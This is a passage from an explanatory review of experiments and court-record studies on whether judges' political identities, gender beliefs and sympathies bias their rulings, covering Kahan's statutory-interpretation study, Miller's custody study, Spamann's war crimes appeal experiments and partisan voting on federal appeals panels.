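A small study can miss a real effect, so failing to find one does not show that there is none. Kahan and colleagues therefore calculated likelihood ratios that compare the hypothesis that judges have no bias with hypotheses that they have a bias of a particular size.

For each ratio, they drew two bell curves of the same width. One is centred on zero, for the hypothesis of no effect, and the other on the rival hypothesis, such as an effect of 10 points. The width is set by the standard error of the judges' estimate, about 6 points. The height of each curve at the observed result, −5, shows how well that hypothesis predicted it. The curve for no effect is about 20 times as high there as the curve for 10 points, so the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1.

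| No effect compared with | Judges | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points, as in the public | Too large to be worth stating | More than 100 to 1 |
| 10 points | About 20 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| 5 points | 2.7 to 1 | About 1 to 1 |

Kahan and colleagues leave the prior odds to the reader. A reader who initially thought no effect and a 10-point effect equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 95%. The evidence favours no effect over a 5-point effect much less strongly. A sceptic who began with odds of 1:4 for no effect against a 5-point effect would end at 2.7:4, a probability of about 40% for no effect, and could reasonably still think that judges probably have a small bias.

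The ratio of 20 to 1 also depends a good deal on the judges' estimate having happened to fall 5 points below zero. An estimate of exactly zero, with the same standard error, would have given a ratio of only about 4 to 1. A strict Bayesian calculation should count the extra 5 points as evidence against a positive bias. But a difference of that size is well within ordinary sampling error, so another sample of equally unbiased judges could easily have produced a much weaker ratio. The ratio shrinks quickly as the estimate rises, as the lawyers' estimate of 2 points shows.

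The judges' 95% interval runs from −17 to 7 points, so it includes a bias large enough to matter to most litigants. At 7 points, the bias would be about a third as large as the public's, and roughly seven in every hundred rulings on a case like these would depend on whose side the defendant was on.

The researchers calculated in advance that groups of 225 would give them a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect of 11 points, half the size of the public's. Given the standard error they actually obtained, an 11-point effect in judges would have reached conventional statistical significance slightly less than half the time. The study could still reliably detect a bias as large as the public's.

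The experiment could not distinguish judges from lawyers either. The ratios in the table look better for judges, but Kahan and colleagues warn against concluding that judges are more neutral. In a direct comparison, the gap was 8 points (±19), and the data were only 1.2 times as likely under a true gap of 10 points as under no gap. The researchers reject the hypothesis of acquired neutrality, that only the habit of judging protects people, because lawyers without that habit seemed to resist the bias too. They also suggest that researchers who cannot recruit judges may study lawyers instead. That would be convenient, but an uncertainty of 19 points leaves room for a sizeable difference between the two professions.

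### Law students and the claim about training

Law students provide the best test of the claim that training causes the protection, but their results are the least clear. Their average effect of 12 points (±14) is compatible with no bias. It is also compatible with a bias as large as the public's, because the gap between the two groups was 10 points (±15). The likelihood ratios favour an effect in between, with 10 points fitting the students' results more than twice as well as an effect as large as the public's and nearly twice as well as 5 points.

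This average hides an odd result on the water containers, where students of both outlooks were harsher on the aid workers than on the fence builders. The difference was 27 points among hierarchical individualist students, who behaved much like laypeople of the same outlook. It was 11 points among egalitarian communitarian students, who leaned the opposite way from laypeople of their outlook. On the leak, both groups of students favoured their own side, by 21 and 15 points in the raw figures, more than the public did.

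Kahan and colleagues take the students' results as a sign that law school begins to build professional judgment and practice completes it. In support, they cite an earlier experiment in which students, but not judges, let their politics affect rulings on whether to admit evidence about the death penalty. They also find it notable that students showed any resistance. Law students probably reason more skilfully than the average person, which on Kahan's view should have made them more biased than the public.

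The study does not establish a difference between students and lawyers. The gap is 10 points, and combining the two groups' intervals gives an uncertainty of about 20. The gap between students and judges is 17 points, with an uncertainty of about 18, so it just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The order of the four groups (public, students, lawyers, judges) is the one a theory of training predicts, which is some evidence for that theory. But only the gaps between the public and lawyers and between the public and judges clearly exceed chance.

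Something other than training could explain those two gaps. Lawyers and judges differ from the public in education, income and practice at reading dense text. People who dislike taking sides may also be more likely to choose law, or to be chosen as judges by voters or governors. Law students are well educated and have already chosen law, so if they clearly showed more bias than lawyers, that would help rule out education and the choice of law as explanations. A firmer test would be to follow the same students from their first term into practice and check whether their bias shrinks.

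### How far two cases reach

The study's intervals show how much the results might change with a different sample of judges ruling on the same two cases, but not with different cases. There is reason to think the results could vary a lot between cases, since the effect among the public was nearly twice as large in the water containers case as in the leak case. Two cases are too few to estimate that variation with any confidence.

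Both cases also involved agreed facts, and participants only had to choose between two readings of a phrase. Trial judges spend much of their time on other tasks, such as deciding which witness to believe or how long a sentence should be. Kahan's study using a film of demonstrators showed that group loyalty can change what laypeople think they saw, but the new experiment did not test whether judges watching such a film would be less affected. If professionals resist the influence of group loyalty only in tasks they are trained for, a result about statutes may not apply to judging whether a protester shoved someone.

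In *Are judges simply ‘politicians in robes’?*, co-author Evans (2015) concedes two more limits of the experiment. It included no constitutional questions, which may leave judges more room to apply their own theories of how legal institutions should work. It also tested only state judges, so its results may not apply to the Supreme Court. Her summary is a little more cautious than the article's. She writes that ideology influenced judges "far less" than it influenced the public, which the data support well. The article's stronger claim that judges were unaffected depends on how one reads the likelihood ratios.

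The conditions were artificial too. As participants read in the instructions, a real judge would do more research and hear arguments, and an appeal judge would consult colleagues. These steps might correct a biased first impression or supply better arguments for it. In a survey, a judge's friends and voters never learn of the ruling, whereas a real decision to fine the builders of a border fence could seriously harm an elected judge's standing with them. That pressure is partly conscious self-interest, which differs from identity-protective cognition, but it may also strengthen the unconscious motive.

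Research on more judges and more cases points in a broadly similar direction. Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor, and Andrew Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, ran 25 experiments on more than 2,200 judges. In *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, they report that judges' politics had either no overall effect or a small one, which is consistent with the small bias that the 2016 study's intervals leave open. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (2017), however, they review mostly real decisions and conclude that judges' politics do seem to matter when politics is central to a case. In the littering and disclosure cases, the politics came only from the parties, not the statutes, and a trained reader had good legal grounds for ignoring it.

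### Climate change, marijuana and the judges' other opinions

The hypothesis of domain-specific immunity also holds that lawyers and judges are as vulnerable as anyone else to identity-protective cognition on questions outside the law. To test this, the researchers asked participants to rate how much risk each of eight things posed to "human health, safety, or prosperity", from none at all to very high. Four were environmental: global warming, nuclear power, air pollution and water pollution. The other four concerned what the researchers call social deviance: legalising marijuana, teenage pregnancy, drug trafficking and domestic terrorism.

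In all four groups, egalitarian communitarians were more worried about global warming than hierarchical individualists were, and hierarchical communitarians were more worried about legal marijuana than egalitarian individualists were. Judges who had agreed about the water containers and the leak divided over these risks by worldview, as the public did.

According to the study's regression coefficients, the gap on environmental risk between moderately committed people with opposing outlooks was about 1.4 standard deviations in the public, 1.1 in students and judges, and 0.7 in lawyers. On social deviance the gaps were much smaller, about 0.3 in the public and lawyers and 0.4 in students and judges. Although lawyers were only half as divided as the public over the environment, Kahan and colleagues argue that the differences do not form the pattern one would expect if legal practice or judging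 protected people from identity-protective cognition. Judges were more divided than lawyers despite having at least as much legal experience, and on social deviance the public was the least divided group or close to it.

Kahan and colleagues call this pattern of opinion the signature of identity-protective reasoning. Kahan likewise wrote in *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, a post on the blog of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that the judges "displayed signs of biased information processing" on these risks. But the study tested for bias less rigorously on the risks than on the legal cases. For the legal cases, the researchers changed whose side would benefit and checked whether the rulings changed. For the risks, they varied nothing and gave people no evidence to weigh, but only recorded their opinions and found that these correlated with their values.

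Kahan's own example of the six partisans and the climate study shows why that is not enough. Unbiased people can end up further apart if they start from different beliefs or already know different things. A widening gap therefore cannot show bias, and neither can a gap that researchers measure only once. An egalitarian judge and a hierarchical judge could disagree because they have read different newspapers for thirty years, even if both weighed what they read fairly.

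The risk question also mixes facts with values. How much marijuana legalisation threatens "prosperity" or "health" depends partly on what someone counts as harm and how much that harm matters to them. Two judges could agree on every prediction about drug use and still choose different points on the scale.

There is still a decent case for the researchers' reading. They chose these eight risks because earlier studies had linked them to identity-protective cognition in the public, and some of those studies varied the group's stake, as in the experiment on scientists' credentials. Climate change and nuclear power depend on separate bodies of evidence, so differences in knowledge don't obviously explain why opinions about both would line up with views on equality. Judges also have no professional training in climate science that would set them apart from other educated adults.

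Each of these arguments has a gap. People with similar values tend to trust the same sources, so their beliefs about unrelated risks could line up even if each person weighed the evidence they received fairly. The gap in the first argument is more awkward, because it assumes that judges think like the public. Kahan and colleagues strongly object to that assumption as question-begging when other scholars make it about legal reasoning. They can fairly say that it is safer outside the law, where judges have no special skill under their theory. But this part of the experiment was meant to find out whether judges lack special protection there.

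Two of the four hypotheses, domain-specific immunity and general immunity, both predict neutral rulings, so the legal cases cannot distinguish them. General immunity is the idea that legal training protects people whatever they are thinking about. Only the risk ratings count against it, and it remains possible if those ratings reflect different starting beliefs. Kahan's earlier work on skilled reasoners makes general immunity seem unlikely, but Stagnaro and colleagues did not find that more numerate people are more biased, which weakens that argument.

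Researchers could settle this question with methods that Kahan's group has already used on the public, for example by repeating the experiment on scientists' credentials with judges. If judges accept a meteorologist's expertise only when he agrees with their side, they are prone to identity-protective cognition outside the law, by the same standard that the 2016 experiment used to find them resistant to it in legal decisions.

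## Other experiments with sitting judges

Only a few other experiments with sitting judges come close to testing for identity-protective cognition. Most test for the influence of a judge's opinions, or for biases that don't depend on group loyalty. A judge who goes easier on a defendant for weeping in court, for example, has let an irrelevant fact affect the verdict, but judges of every political outlook might do the same.

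### Sympathy effects and identity effects

In an invented example, conservative and liberal judges decide whether a prisoner should get early release. Half of them read that he writes to his sick father every day, and the other half read that he insults the guards. Conservatives and liberals both release him 70% of the time after reading about the letters and 40% of the time after reading about the insults. Sympathy changes the release rate by 30 percentage points, but the identity effect is zero because the judges' politics make no difference.

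Suppose the prisoner campaigns for gun control in one version and against it in the other. Conservative judges release the opponent of gun control 70% of the time and the supporter 40% of the time, and liberal judges do the reverse. The identity effect is 30 percentage points. But with equal numbers of conservative and liberal judges, each campaigner is released 55% of the time, so a researcher who ignored the judges' politics would conclude that the judges were unbiased.

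A researcher looking for one of these effects can therefore miss the other. Kahan and colleagues averaged their results over opposing outlooks, which removes any sympathy that all judges share. Researchers who study sympathy usually pool their judges, so opposite loyalties would cancel out. The two effects can also overlap. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) point out in *Heart Versus Head* that judges may feel more empathy for litigants whose positions match their own political or cultural views.

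### How large the effect of politics is

Rachlinski and Wistrich ran their 25 experiments on judges' politics with Chris Guthrie, a law professor, using bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. The overall effect of a judge's politics was either zero or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

A standard deviation measures how widely a set of decisions is spread. Suppose many judges sentence the same burglar, and within each political group the sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months. If the quarter of a standard deviation refers to the gap between conservative and liberal judges, the two groups' averages differ by 3 months, and their sentences overlap almost entirely. A randomly chosen judge from the harsher group would give a longer sentence than a randomly chosen judge from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

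If judges split about evenly on a yes-or-no ruling, the same effect would be a gap of about 12 percentage points, such as 56% against 44%. That is more than half the size of the public's identity effect in the 2016 experiment and above the 95% interval for judges. But the gap is an identity effect only if it reverses when the parties change sides. It would not reverse if conservative judges gave every burglar an extra 3 months.

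An average over so many ordinary disputes could also hide a larger effect in the few cases where a judge's group has something at stake.

### Research on the death penalty

A 1999 experiment tested whether judges and law students weigh research by its conclusion. The participants, who included sitting state court judges, read summaries of two US Supreme Court cases on the death penalty and of the social science research cited in the court's opinions. The experimenters altered the research to support the death penalty in some versions and not in others. Participants rated how relevant the research was, whether a court should admit it and how much it should affect the decision. They gave their own views on the death penalty only afterwards.

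In one of the two cases, the court had used research to make new law that applied generally. For that case, participants rated the research more highly when it matched their own view of the death penalty. More background in science did not weaken the bias.

Kahan and colleagues cite this experiment as showing bias in students but not in judges. The original researchers, however, attribute the bias to the participants in general, with no exception for judges. They found that the ratings were related to people's opinions of the death penalty but not to their political views. The experiment is therefore poor support for a difference between students and judges.

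The study is also a test of confirmation bias more than of identity-protective cognition, because it sorted people by their opinion on the issue, as the 1979 experiment on capital punishment did. A person's view of the death penalty can signal membership in a group, but if group loyalty had caused the bias, general political views would probably have predicted the ratings at least a little.

### Gender beliefs in custody and workplace cases

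The strongest experimental evidence that judges lack special protection from bias comes from a study by Andrea Miller, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. A group representing trial judges asked for the research because its members wanted to know whether bias affected their decisions, and their state's supreme court paid for it. Miller tested 619 sitting trial judges and 504 laypeople, according to a University of Illinois news release (2018). Judges received a case only if they had recent experience with that type of case, which makes the study a fair test of whether experience in a domain protects judges from bias there. A custody dispute went to 372 of the judges and a workplace discrimination claim to 514.

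In the first of the two cases described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), a divorcing mother and father both wanted primary custody of their two children. Both worked full time and sometimes had trouble fitting childcare around their jobs. Miller varied only the race and gender of the people in the dispute between versions, and this part of the research concerns gender.

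On average, judges gave the mother about half a day a week more with the children than they gave the father, while laypeople gave her 0.15 of a day more. Only 3% of the judges gave the father more time than the mother. After ruling, everyone answered questions about gender roles, such as whether children are better off when their father is the main earner. The more strongly judges supported traditional roles, the more time they had given the mother.

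In the second case, an employee took six weeks of paid leave to care for an adopted baby, missed out on a promotion and sued for sex discrimination. The employee was a woman in one version and a man in the other. Judges and laypeople both saw more merit in the woman's claim overall. But the more a judge supported traditional gender roles, the more likely that judge was to rule against her. Judges with traditional views were also more likely than laypeople with similar views to dismiss the case or rule against the woman.

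According to the University of Illinois, judges with more experience in family law tended to make more biased decisions than those with less, which surprised Miller. The title of Miller's paper, *Expertise Fails to Attenuate Gendered Biases in Judicial Decision-Making*, makes the weaker claim that expertise did not reduce bias.

The custody case shows two different biases. The first is the average lean of half a day, which most judges shared, like the sympathy for the devoted son in the invented example. Judges showed more of this bias than laypeople, but a shared bias is not evidence of loyalty to opposing groups. The second is the link between a judge's gender beliefs and the ruling. It is closer to an identity effect, because support for traditional gender roles resembles a hierarchical worldview, and a ruling that keeps a mother at home with her children suits that outlook.

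Even so, Miller's design cannot separate loyalty from prior belief as an explanation for the link. Some of the questions about gender roles concern facts, and a judge who believes that children do better with a father at work and a mother at home might give the mother more time for the children's sake. Tappin and colleagues raised the same problem about experiments on the public.

The comparison with laypeople in the workplace case has a weakness too. Judges may dismiss more claims of every kind than laypeople do, because they know what a plaintiff has to prove. Showing that traditional judges are more biased than traditional laypeople would require evidence that the gap between the two groups was larger for the woman's claim than for the man's. The pattern among the judges is firmer evidence, because judges with different gender beliefs read the same claim and had much the same training.

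Miller treated the gender of the parties as legally irrelevant in both cases, but it still affected the decisions of judges with recent experience of such cases. Whether the cause was loyalty or belief, the judges' personal views affected a task from their daily work, so the results still count against the idea that training keeps irrelevant considerations out.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest why experience might not help here. A family judge sees hundreds of divorcing couples but rarely learns how the children fared, and never learns how they would have fared under a different order. The judge does repeatedly see which parent had been doing most of the childcare. If that was usually the mother, experience could strengthen the expectation that children belong with her, even when the parents are equally qualified.

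Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, describes two other experiments in which judges favored women. In the first, with 355 responses from judges, 56% allowed a mother to relocate with her child and 42% allowed a father to do so. In the second, judges sentenced a man to 14.2 months on average and a woman to 11.3 months, about a fifth less. Like the half-day difference in Miller's custody case, these are biases that judges share, so they are evidence about stereotypes and sympathy rather than group loyalty.

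### Whether judges can set sympathy aside

American federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", and most say they do. Wistrich and colleagues collected such claims. When senators asked Elena Kagan whether a Supreme Court justice should ever rely on feelings in a very close case, she answered, "it's law all the way down". The appeals judge Frank Coffin conceded that judges feel instant liking or repugnance for a party, but thought that in most chambers these reactions do not survive intense study.

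A classic 1966 study of American juries gives these claims some support. It attributed about a fifth of the disagreements between judges and juries over criminal verdicts to the jury's sympathies. But the judges themselves supplied the explanations, and a judge who shared the jury's sympathies would have had no disagreement to explain.

Wistrich and colleagues gave judges six hypothetical cases and varied how sympathetic the litigants were. The cases concerned illegal immigration, medical marijuana, a strip search, credit card debt, a search for narcotics and environmental pollution. The researchers concluded that judges could not set aside their feelings about litigants. Several of the topics divide Americans politically, but the experiments tested whether judges in general favour sympathetic litigants.

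Not everyone regards this as a failing. Justice William Brennan credited one of his best-known opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, to his empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits, and he thought passion was desirable in judging. One can agree with Brennan that empathy helps a judge see how a rule affects people and still object when two litigants with the same legal claim get different rulings because one is more likeable.

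### The two generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether sympathy influences judges under unusually realistic conditions. Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, recruited federal judges attending a programme there and gave each of them 55 minutes to work on an appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The judges had briefs, a list of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and an earlier decision, much as they would in a real appeal.

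The defendant was a general whose army had supplied ammunition, fuel, training and salaries to an armed group in Bosnia. He knew that the group was shelling civilians and committing other grave crimes, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting those crimes. The only legal question on appeal was whether a person aids a crime only if the help is "specifically directed" at it, as his lawyers argued, or whether knowingly giving substantial help is enough, as the prosecution argued. The prosecution accepted that his help had not been specifically directed, so he had to go free if the law required that.

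The experimenters varied two things. Some judges received an earlier decision in which the tribunal had considered the question at length and rejected the requirement. Others received one that mentioned specific direction while explaining something else. The second change was to the general himself, and the study's *Online Appendix* shows exactly how the two versions differed:

| | Borislav Vuković | Ante Horvat |
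|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Serb | Croat |
| After retiring | Chairs the United Serbia Party and advises on "Serb victims of Albanian persecution" | Vice-chairs a commission for reconciliation between Croatia and Bosnia |
| How he learned of the crimes | Diplomatic reports from the United Nations, among other sources | NATO briefings, during meetings about enforcing a no-fly zone, among other sources |
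| Attitude in his appeal | No statement of regret | Deep regret at the bloodshed, though he denies responsibility |

None of this bears on what "aiding and abetting" means. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn predicted that the earlier decision would matter more than the general's character. But the earlier decision had no detectable effect, while the share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two generals.

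The sample was only 32 judges, as Spamann and Klöhn note in the working version of their paper. If 16 of them saw each general, the 45-point gap amounts to about seven judges. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, so the effect was very probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of about 15 to 75 points.

The experiment also changed several features of the general at once, so nobody can tell whether the judges responded to his regret, his politics or his nationality. The meetings with NATO might have made Horvat seem like an ally to American judges. Part of the 45 points could then be a kind of group loyalty that all the judges shared, which pooled results cannot distinguish from ordinary sympathy.

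A larger experiment makes it less likely that the American result was a fluke. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. An early summary, *The ICTY Experiment*, reported that the defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic character had a detectable effect on the verdict and that the earlier decision did not. In the published paper, the earlier decision had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant attributes.

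### Students who followed the law

Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools on the war crimes appeal. The judges' decisions followed sympathy and not the earlier decision, while the students' did the opposite. The two groups also consulted different documents and gave different written reasons.

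This result fits poorly with the theory that legal training gradually builds resistance to irrelevant facts. Students had seemed somewhat more biased than judges in the 2016 experiment, but in this one they were better than the judges at setting the defendant's character aside.

One explanation is that the students had recently been practising this exercise in class, where teachers expect them to apply a given precedent to a given set of facts. Judges are used to making final or nearly final decisions, and may first ask who deserves to win. Another explanation is that American judges have no trained situation sense for a Yugoslav war crimes appeal. Defenders of domain-specific immunity could say that the task was outside the judges' domain, but it consisted of reading briefs and deciding what a legal phrase requires, and excluding that work would make the domain very narrow.

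Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Like the students, the model followed the earlier decision and was unaffected by sympathy. The researchers tried various instructions to make it decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

### A car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, found no sympathy effect in a more ordinary case. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute about a car accident, and published their analysis plan beforehand. According to a summary of the design, they varied which party was sympathetic (the plaintiff or the defendant), where the court sat (Wyoming or South Dakota), and where the accident happened (Kansas or Nebraska).

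The choice of states mattered because a judge must sometimes decide which state's law applies to an accident. Some states use a fixed rule, while others use an open-ended standard that asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Spamann and Klerman explain that critics of the open-ended standard predict it will let judges decide in biased ways.

The experiment gave little support to the critics' view that sympathy sways judges. But the researchers also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the rulings or that a fixed rule constrained judges more than a standard. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Those judges may have been partial to injured people in general, regardless of which party the experimenters had made likeable.

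The experiment found no sympathy effect, but it could easily have missed one of 15 or 20 percentage points. With about 30 judges for each version of the parties and an even split in rulings, the 95% interval would extend about 25 points either side of the estimate. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the 45 points for the two generals.

### Written reasons that omit the real influence

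The judges in the war crimes appeal had to write a short explanation of their decision. According to Spamann and Klöhn, these explanations discussed the earlier decision, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the general's personal characteristics. The experiment found that his character had guided the judges and precedent had not, but someone who read only the explanations would conclude the opposite.

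The judges may have been honest. The briefs supplied respectable arguments for both sides, so a judge who felt that Horvat did not deserve 27 years could find the argument about specific direction convincing, write it down and sincerely believe that it had settled the matter. Someone reading any single explanation would find nothing wrong with it. The experimenters could detect the influence only because they had randomly assigned the general and could compare rulings between the two groups of judges.

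This also weakens Coffin's claim that sympathy fades under intense study. The judges had most of an hour and a full set of documents, and they had to explain their decisions, but the gap between the generals was still large. Holste and Spamann (2025) review the field in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and cite work that directly addresses this problem, including experiments by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li on the legal techniques judges use to rationalise biased decisions.

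An identity effect would also not show up in judges' written reasons, because no judge would write that a defendant deserved leniency for sharing the judge's view on abortion.

### Which tasks show resistance

Comparing tasks is more useful than counting the experiments that found bias, because the count does not show how often judges are biased. Rachlinski and Wistrich think research on judges probably concentrates too much on their failings, and they say nobody can yet estimate what share of cases politics or prejudice affects.

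| Experiment | The judges' task | Lean shared across judges | Difference by judges' own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | Interpret a phrase in a statute | Slight, perhaps chance | None detected |
| The 1999 death penalty experiment | Rate research | Not applicable | In one of two cases |
| Miller, custody | Divide children's time between parents | Towards the mother | Yes |
| Miller, workplace | Rule on a discrimination claim | Towards the woman | Yes |
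| Spamann and Klöhn | Decide what aiding and abetting requires | Towards the more sympathetic general | Not tested |
| Klerman and Spamann | Decide a car accident case | None detected | Not tested |

Discretion probably accounts for some of the pattern. A custody order is a matter of degree, so a judge can give one parent an extra half day without breaking a rule or even noticing a preference. The research reviewed in Jotwell makes the same point about custody and sentencing, where the law leaves judges considerable freedom. In the death penalty experiment, the bias appeared where the court was making new law. But discretion cannot explain all of it. The judges in the war crimes appeal could only uphold or overturn the conviction, and sympathy still had a large effect. Some of the judges in the car accident case had to apply an open-ended standard, and the researchers detected no sympathy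 effect.

The moral content of a case fits the results somewhat better. Massacres, capital punishment and the care of children usually arouse stronger feelings than a routine car accident. The 2016 case about water left in the desert is an exception, because migrants' lives were at stake and judges of opposing outlooks still agreed. But a judge in that case could decide whether a water container is "debris" without deciding how much those lives should count. A judge dividing custody has to decide what is good for a child, which is partly a question of values, and beliefs about mothers and fathers are hard to keep out of that decision.

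This explanation rests on a few experiments that differ in several ways at once. The experiment that found resistance tested for loyalty to opposing groups, while most of the experiments that found bias tested for something else. Holste and Spamann report that laypeople usually behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks, which supports the idea that legal training matters. They also find the measured effect of the law on judges' decisions puzzlingly weak. A judge who ignores which side a party is on may still decide the case on grounds other than the law.

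Researchers could separate the type of bias from the type of task by extending the water case. Judges would first rule on whether the defendants had broken the law, as before, and those who found a violation would then set a fine of $0 to $500 per container. If training protects only the interpretation of legal texts, judges with opposing worldviews should agree on the violation but fine the other side's activists more than their own.

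## Political patterns in real court decisions

In the 2016 experiment, judges with opposing worldviews interpreted statutes the same way regardless of which side stood to gain, but in real American courts, judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents often rule differently. *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler, 2026) covers 32,771 cases decided by three-judge panels of the federal appeals courts between 2017 and 2025. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a conservative result about 46% of the time, and the rate was about 22 percentage points higher for panels of three Republican appointees.

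The 22-point gap between panels is not an identity effect, though it happens to equal the average identity effect that Kahan and colleagues estimated for the public. The gap could be just as large if Republican appointees were stricter with every criminal defendant, whatever the defendant's politics, so the court records and the experiment could both be right. They also involve different judges, since the experiment tested state judges and most research on court records concerns federal judges, whom presidents choose partly for their views about law.

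### How far apart the two parties' appointees are

Federal appeals courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so among panels from the same court and year, stronger appeals should not go systematically to one kind of panel. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler compared such panels and found that each additional Republican appointee on a panel raised the share of conservative results by about 7 percentage points. A language model classified the results using a fixed scheme that, for example, always counts a vote for a criminal defendant as liberal.

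The gap between panels was small until the middle of the twentieth century, and the trend since then implies a gap of about 5 points in 1970 and 20 points in 2025. Donald Trump's appointees did not make panels more conservative than other Republican appointees did, but they dissented more. When they sat with two Democratic appointees, their votes were about 4 points more conservative than those of other Republican appointees.

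Votes on Trump's own policies are much more lopsided. In 2025, his appeals court appointees voted 133 times to let his policies take effect and 12 times against, according to a New York Times analysis reported in the ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* (2026).

Klerman (2026), in *Are Trump Judges Different?*, counted votes on challenges to the administration's immigration policies from January to August 2025. In the district and appeals courts, Trump's appointees sided with the government 58% of the time, other Republican appointees 29% and Democratic appointees 21%. Trump appointees aged 55 or under did so 80% of the time and older ones 33%. The percentages for Trump appointees come from only 19 votes, so they are very uncertain. Klerman thinks the most likely explanation for the age difference is that younger judges hope for promotion.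 That would be self-interest, which can produce the same votes as identity-protective cognition. Klerman also points out that Democratic appointees and other Republican appointees in these courts hardly differed, which may mean the law constrains most judges.

### Sentencing by randomly assigned judges

*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2019) linked more than 500,000 federal defendants to the roughly 1,400 judges who sentenced them between 1999 and 2015. Each district court assigns cases to judges at random, and Cohen and Yang confirmed that Republican and Democratic appointees received similar defendants.

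They found that the gap in sentences between Black defendants and similar defendants who were not Black was 3.0 months wider under Republican appointees than under Democratic appointees. If a Democratic appointee gave Black defendants 2 months more than similar defendants of other races, for example, a Republican appointee in the same court would give them 5 months more. The 3.0-month difference is about 65% of the overall racial gap in sentences. Republican appointees also gave women sentences 2.0 months shorter, relative to similar men, than Democratic appointees did.

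In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the federal sentencing guidelines, which had been mandatory, were only advisory. In the first few years afterwards, the gap between sentences for Black and other defendants was 4.7 months larger among Republican appointees than among Democratic appointees, twice the earlier difference. The difference grew because Democratic appointees narrowed their gap once they had more freedom, not because Republican appointees widened theirs.

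Overall racial and gender gaps were smaller among judges with more experience on the bench. This is some evidence that practice helps, but it does not show that the difference between the two parties' appointees shrinks with experience.

### Partisanship in the wording of opinions

Judges could also reveal their politics in how they justify a ruling. In *Motivated reasoning in the field*, Lu and Chen (2025) analysed 318,474 federal appeals court opinions from between 1891 and 2013. They trained language models on a sample of opinions, each labelled with its author's party, then used the models to predict the party for every opinion. They gave the models only the first 512 words of each opinion and replaced the names of people and places so that these could not identify the author. They also trained separate programs to predict a judge's party from the earlier cases an opinion cited.

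Lu and Chen measure polarization as the probability that a program assigns to the judge's true party. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the program assigned all the probability to the correct party. The average score for prose was above 0.5 throughout and rose towards 0.8 after 1950, while the average for citations stayed low and steady but still above chance. On opinions held back from training, the programs identified the party about 70% of the time from prose and 60% from citations, according to the 2024 manuscript of the paper.

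These scores are hard to interpret. Lu and Chen compare them with an earlier study of speeches in Congress, where polarization ranged only from 0.5 to 0.515. Appeals judges' writing is unlikely to be far more partisan than politicians' speeches, so the two studies probably measured different things. The choice of method also changed the result. In an earlier version of this project, Ash, Chen and Lu (2019) counted two-word phrases and found almost no partisanship in prose and more in citations, the reverse of the published result.

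A program could also beat chance by estimating when an opinion was written, because the share of Democratic appointees has varied by decade. As a check, Lu and Chen trained models on randomly shuffled party labels, and the score fell to 0.5. But shuffling also removes any link between party and decade, so the check could not detect this problem.

Even a perfect measure of partisan wording would not necessarily measure motivated reasoning. Lu and Chen assume that an unbiased opinion would give no clue to its author's party. But an opinion upholding a conviction uses different arguments and precedents from one overturning it. If Republican and Democratic appointees sincerely disagree about defendants' rights, a program will be able to distinguish their opinions.

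Lu and Chen's comparisons between situations are more informative. On panels with appointees of both parties, polarization was lower by 0.032 in prose and 0.038 in citations, while dissents were slightly more common. Lu and Chen think that judges write more cautiously when a colleague from the other party could expose a weak argument. Judges on the president's Supreme Court shortlist also cited precedents in a more partisan way during a vacancy, which again suggests that ambition was a motive.

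The 2019 version also reported that motivated reasoning grows with judicial experience. If true, this would count against the idea that practice protects judges, but the main text of the published article does not repeat the claim. In the 2024 manuscript, partisanship in prose did not change with experience. Citations became slightly more partisan among judges with 15 to 25 years on the bench, but the increase was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. This research gives no good reason to think that experience makes judges' reasoning more or less partisan.

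### Which disputes reach a judge

Critics of research on court records can object that judges decide an unusual selection of disputes. When both sides can predict how a court would rule, they usually settle to save the expense, so the remaining disputes are more often ones on which judges disagree. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a well-known 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein on this effect.

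In an invented example, 1,000 workers each have a dispute with their employer. The law is clear in 900 of the disputes, and every judge would rule the same way. In the other 100, Republican appointees would rule for the worker 30% of the time and Democratic appointees 70%. The parties settle 840 of the clear disputes and 60 of the close ones.

| | Clear disputes | Close disputes | Gap between the parties' appointees |
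|---|---|---|---|
| If judges decided all 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 4 points |
| The 100 that judges decide | 60 | 40 | 16 points |
| Only the close cases among those | 0 | 40 | 40 points |

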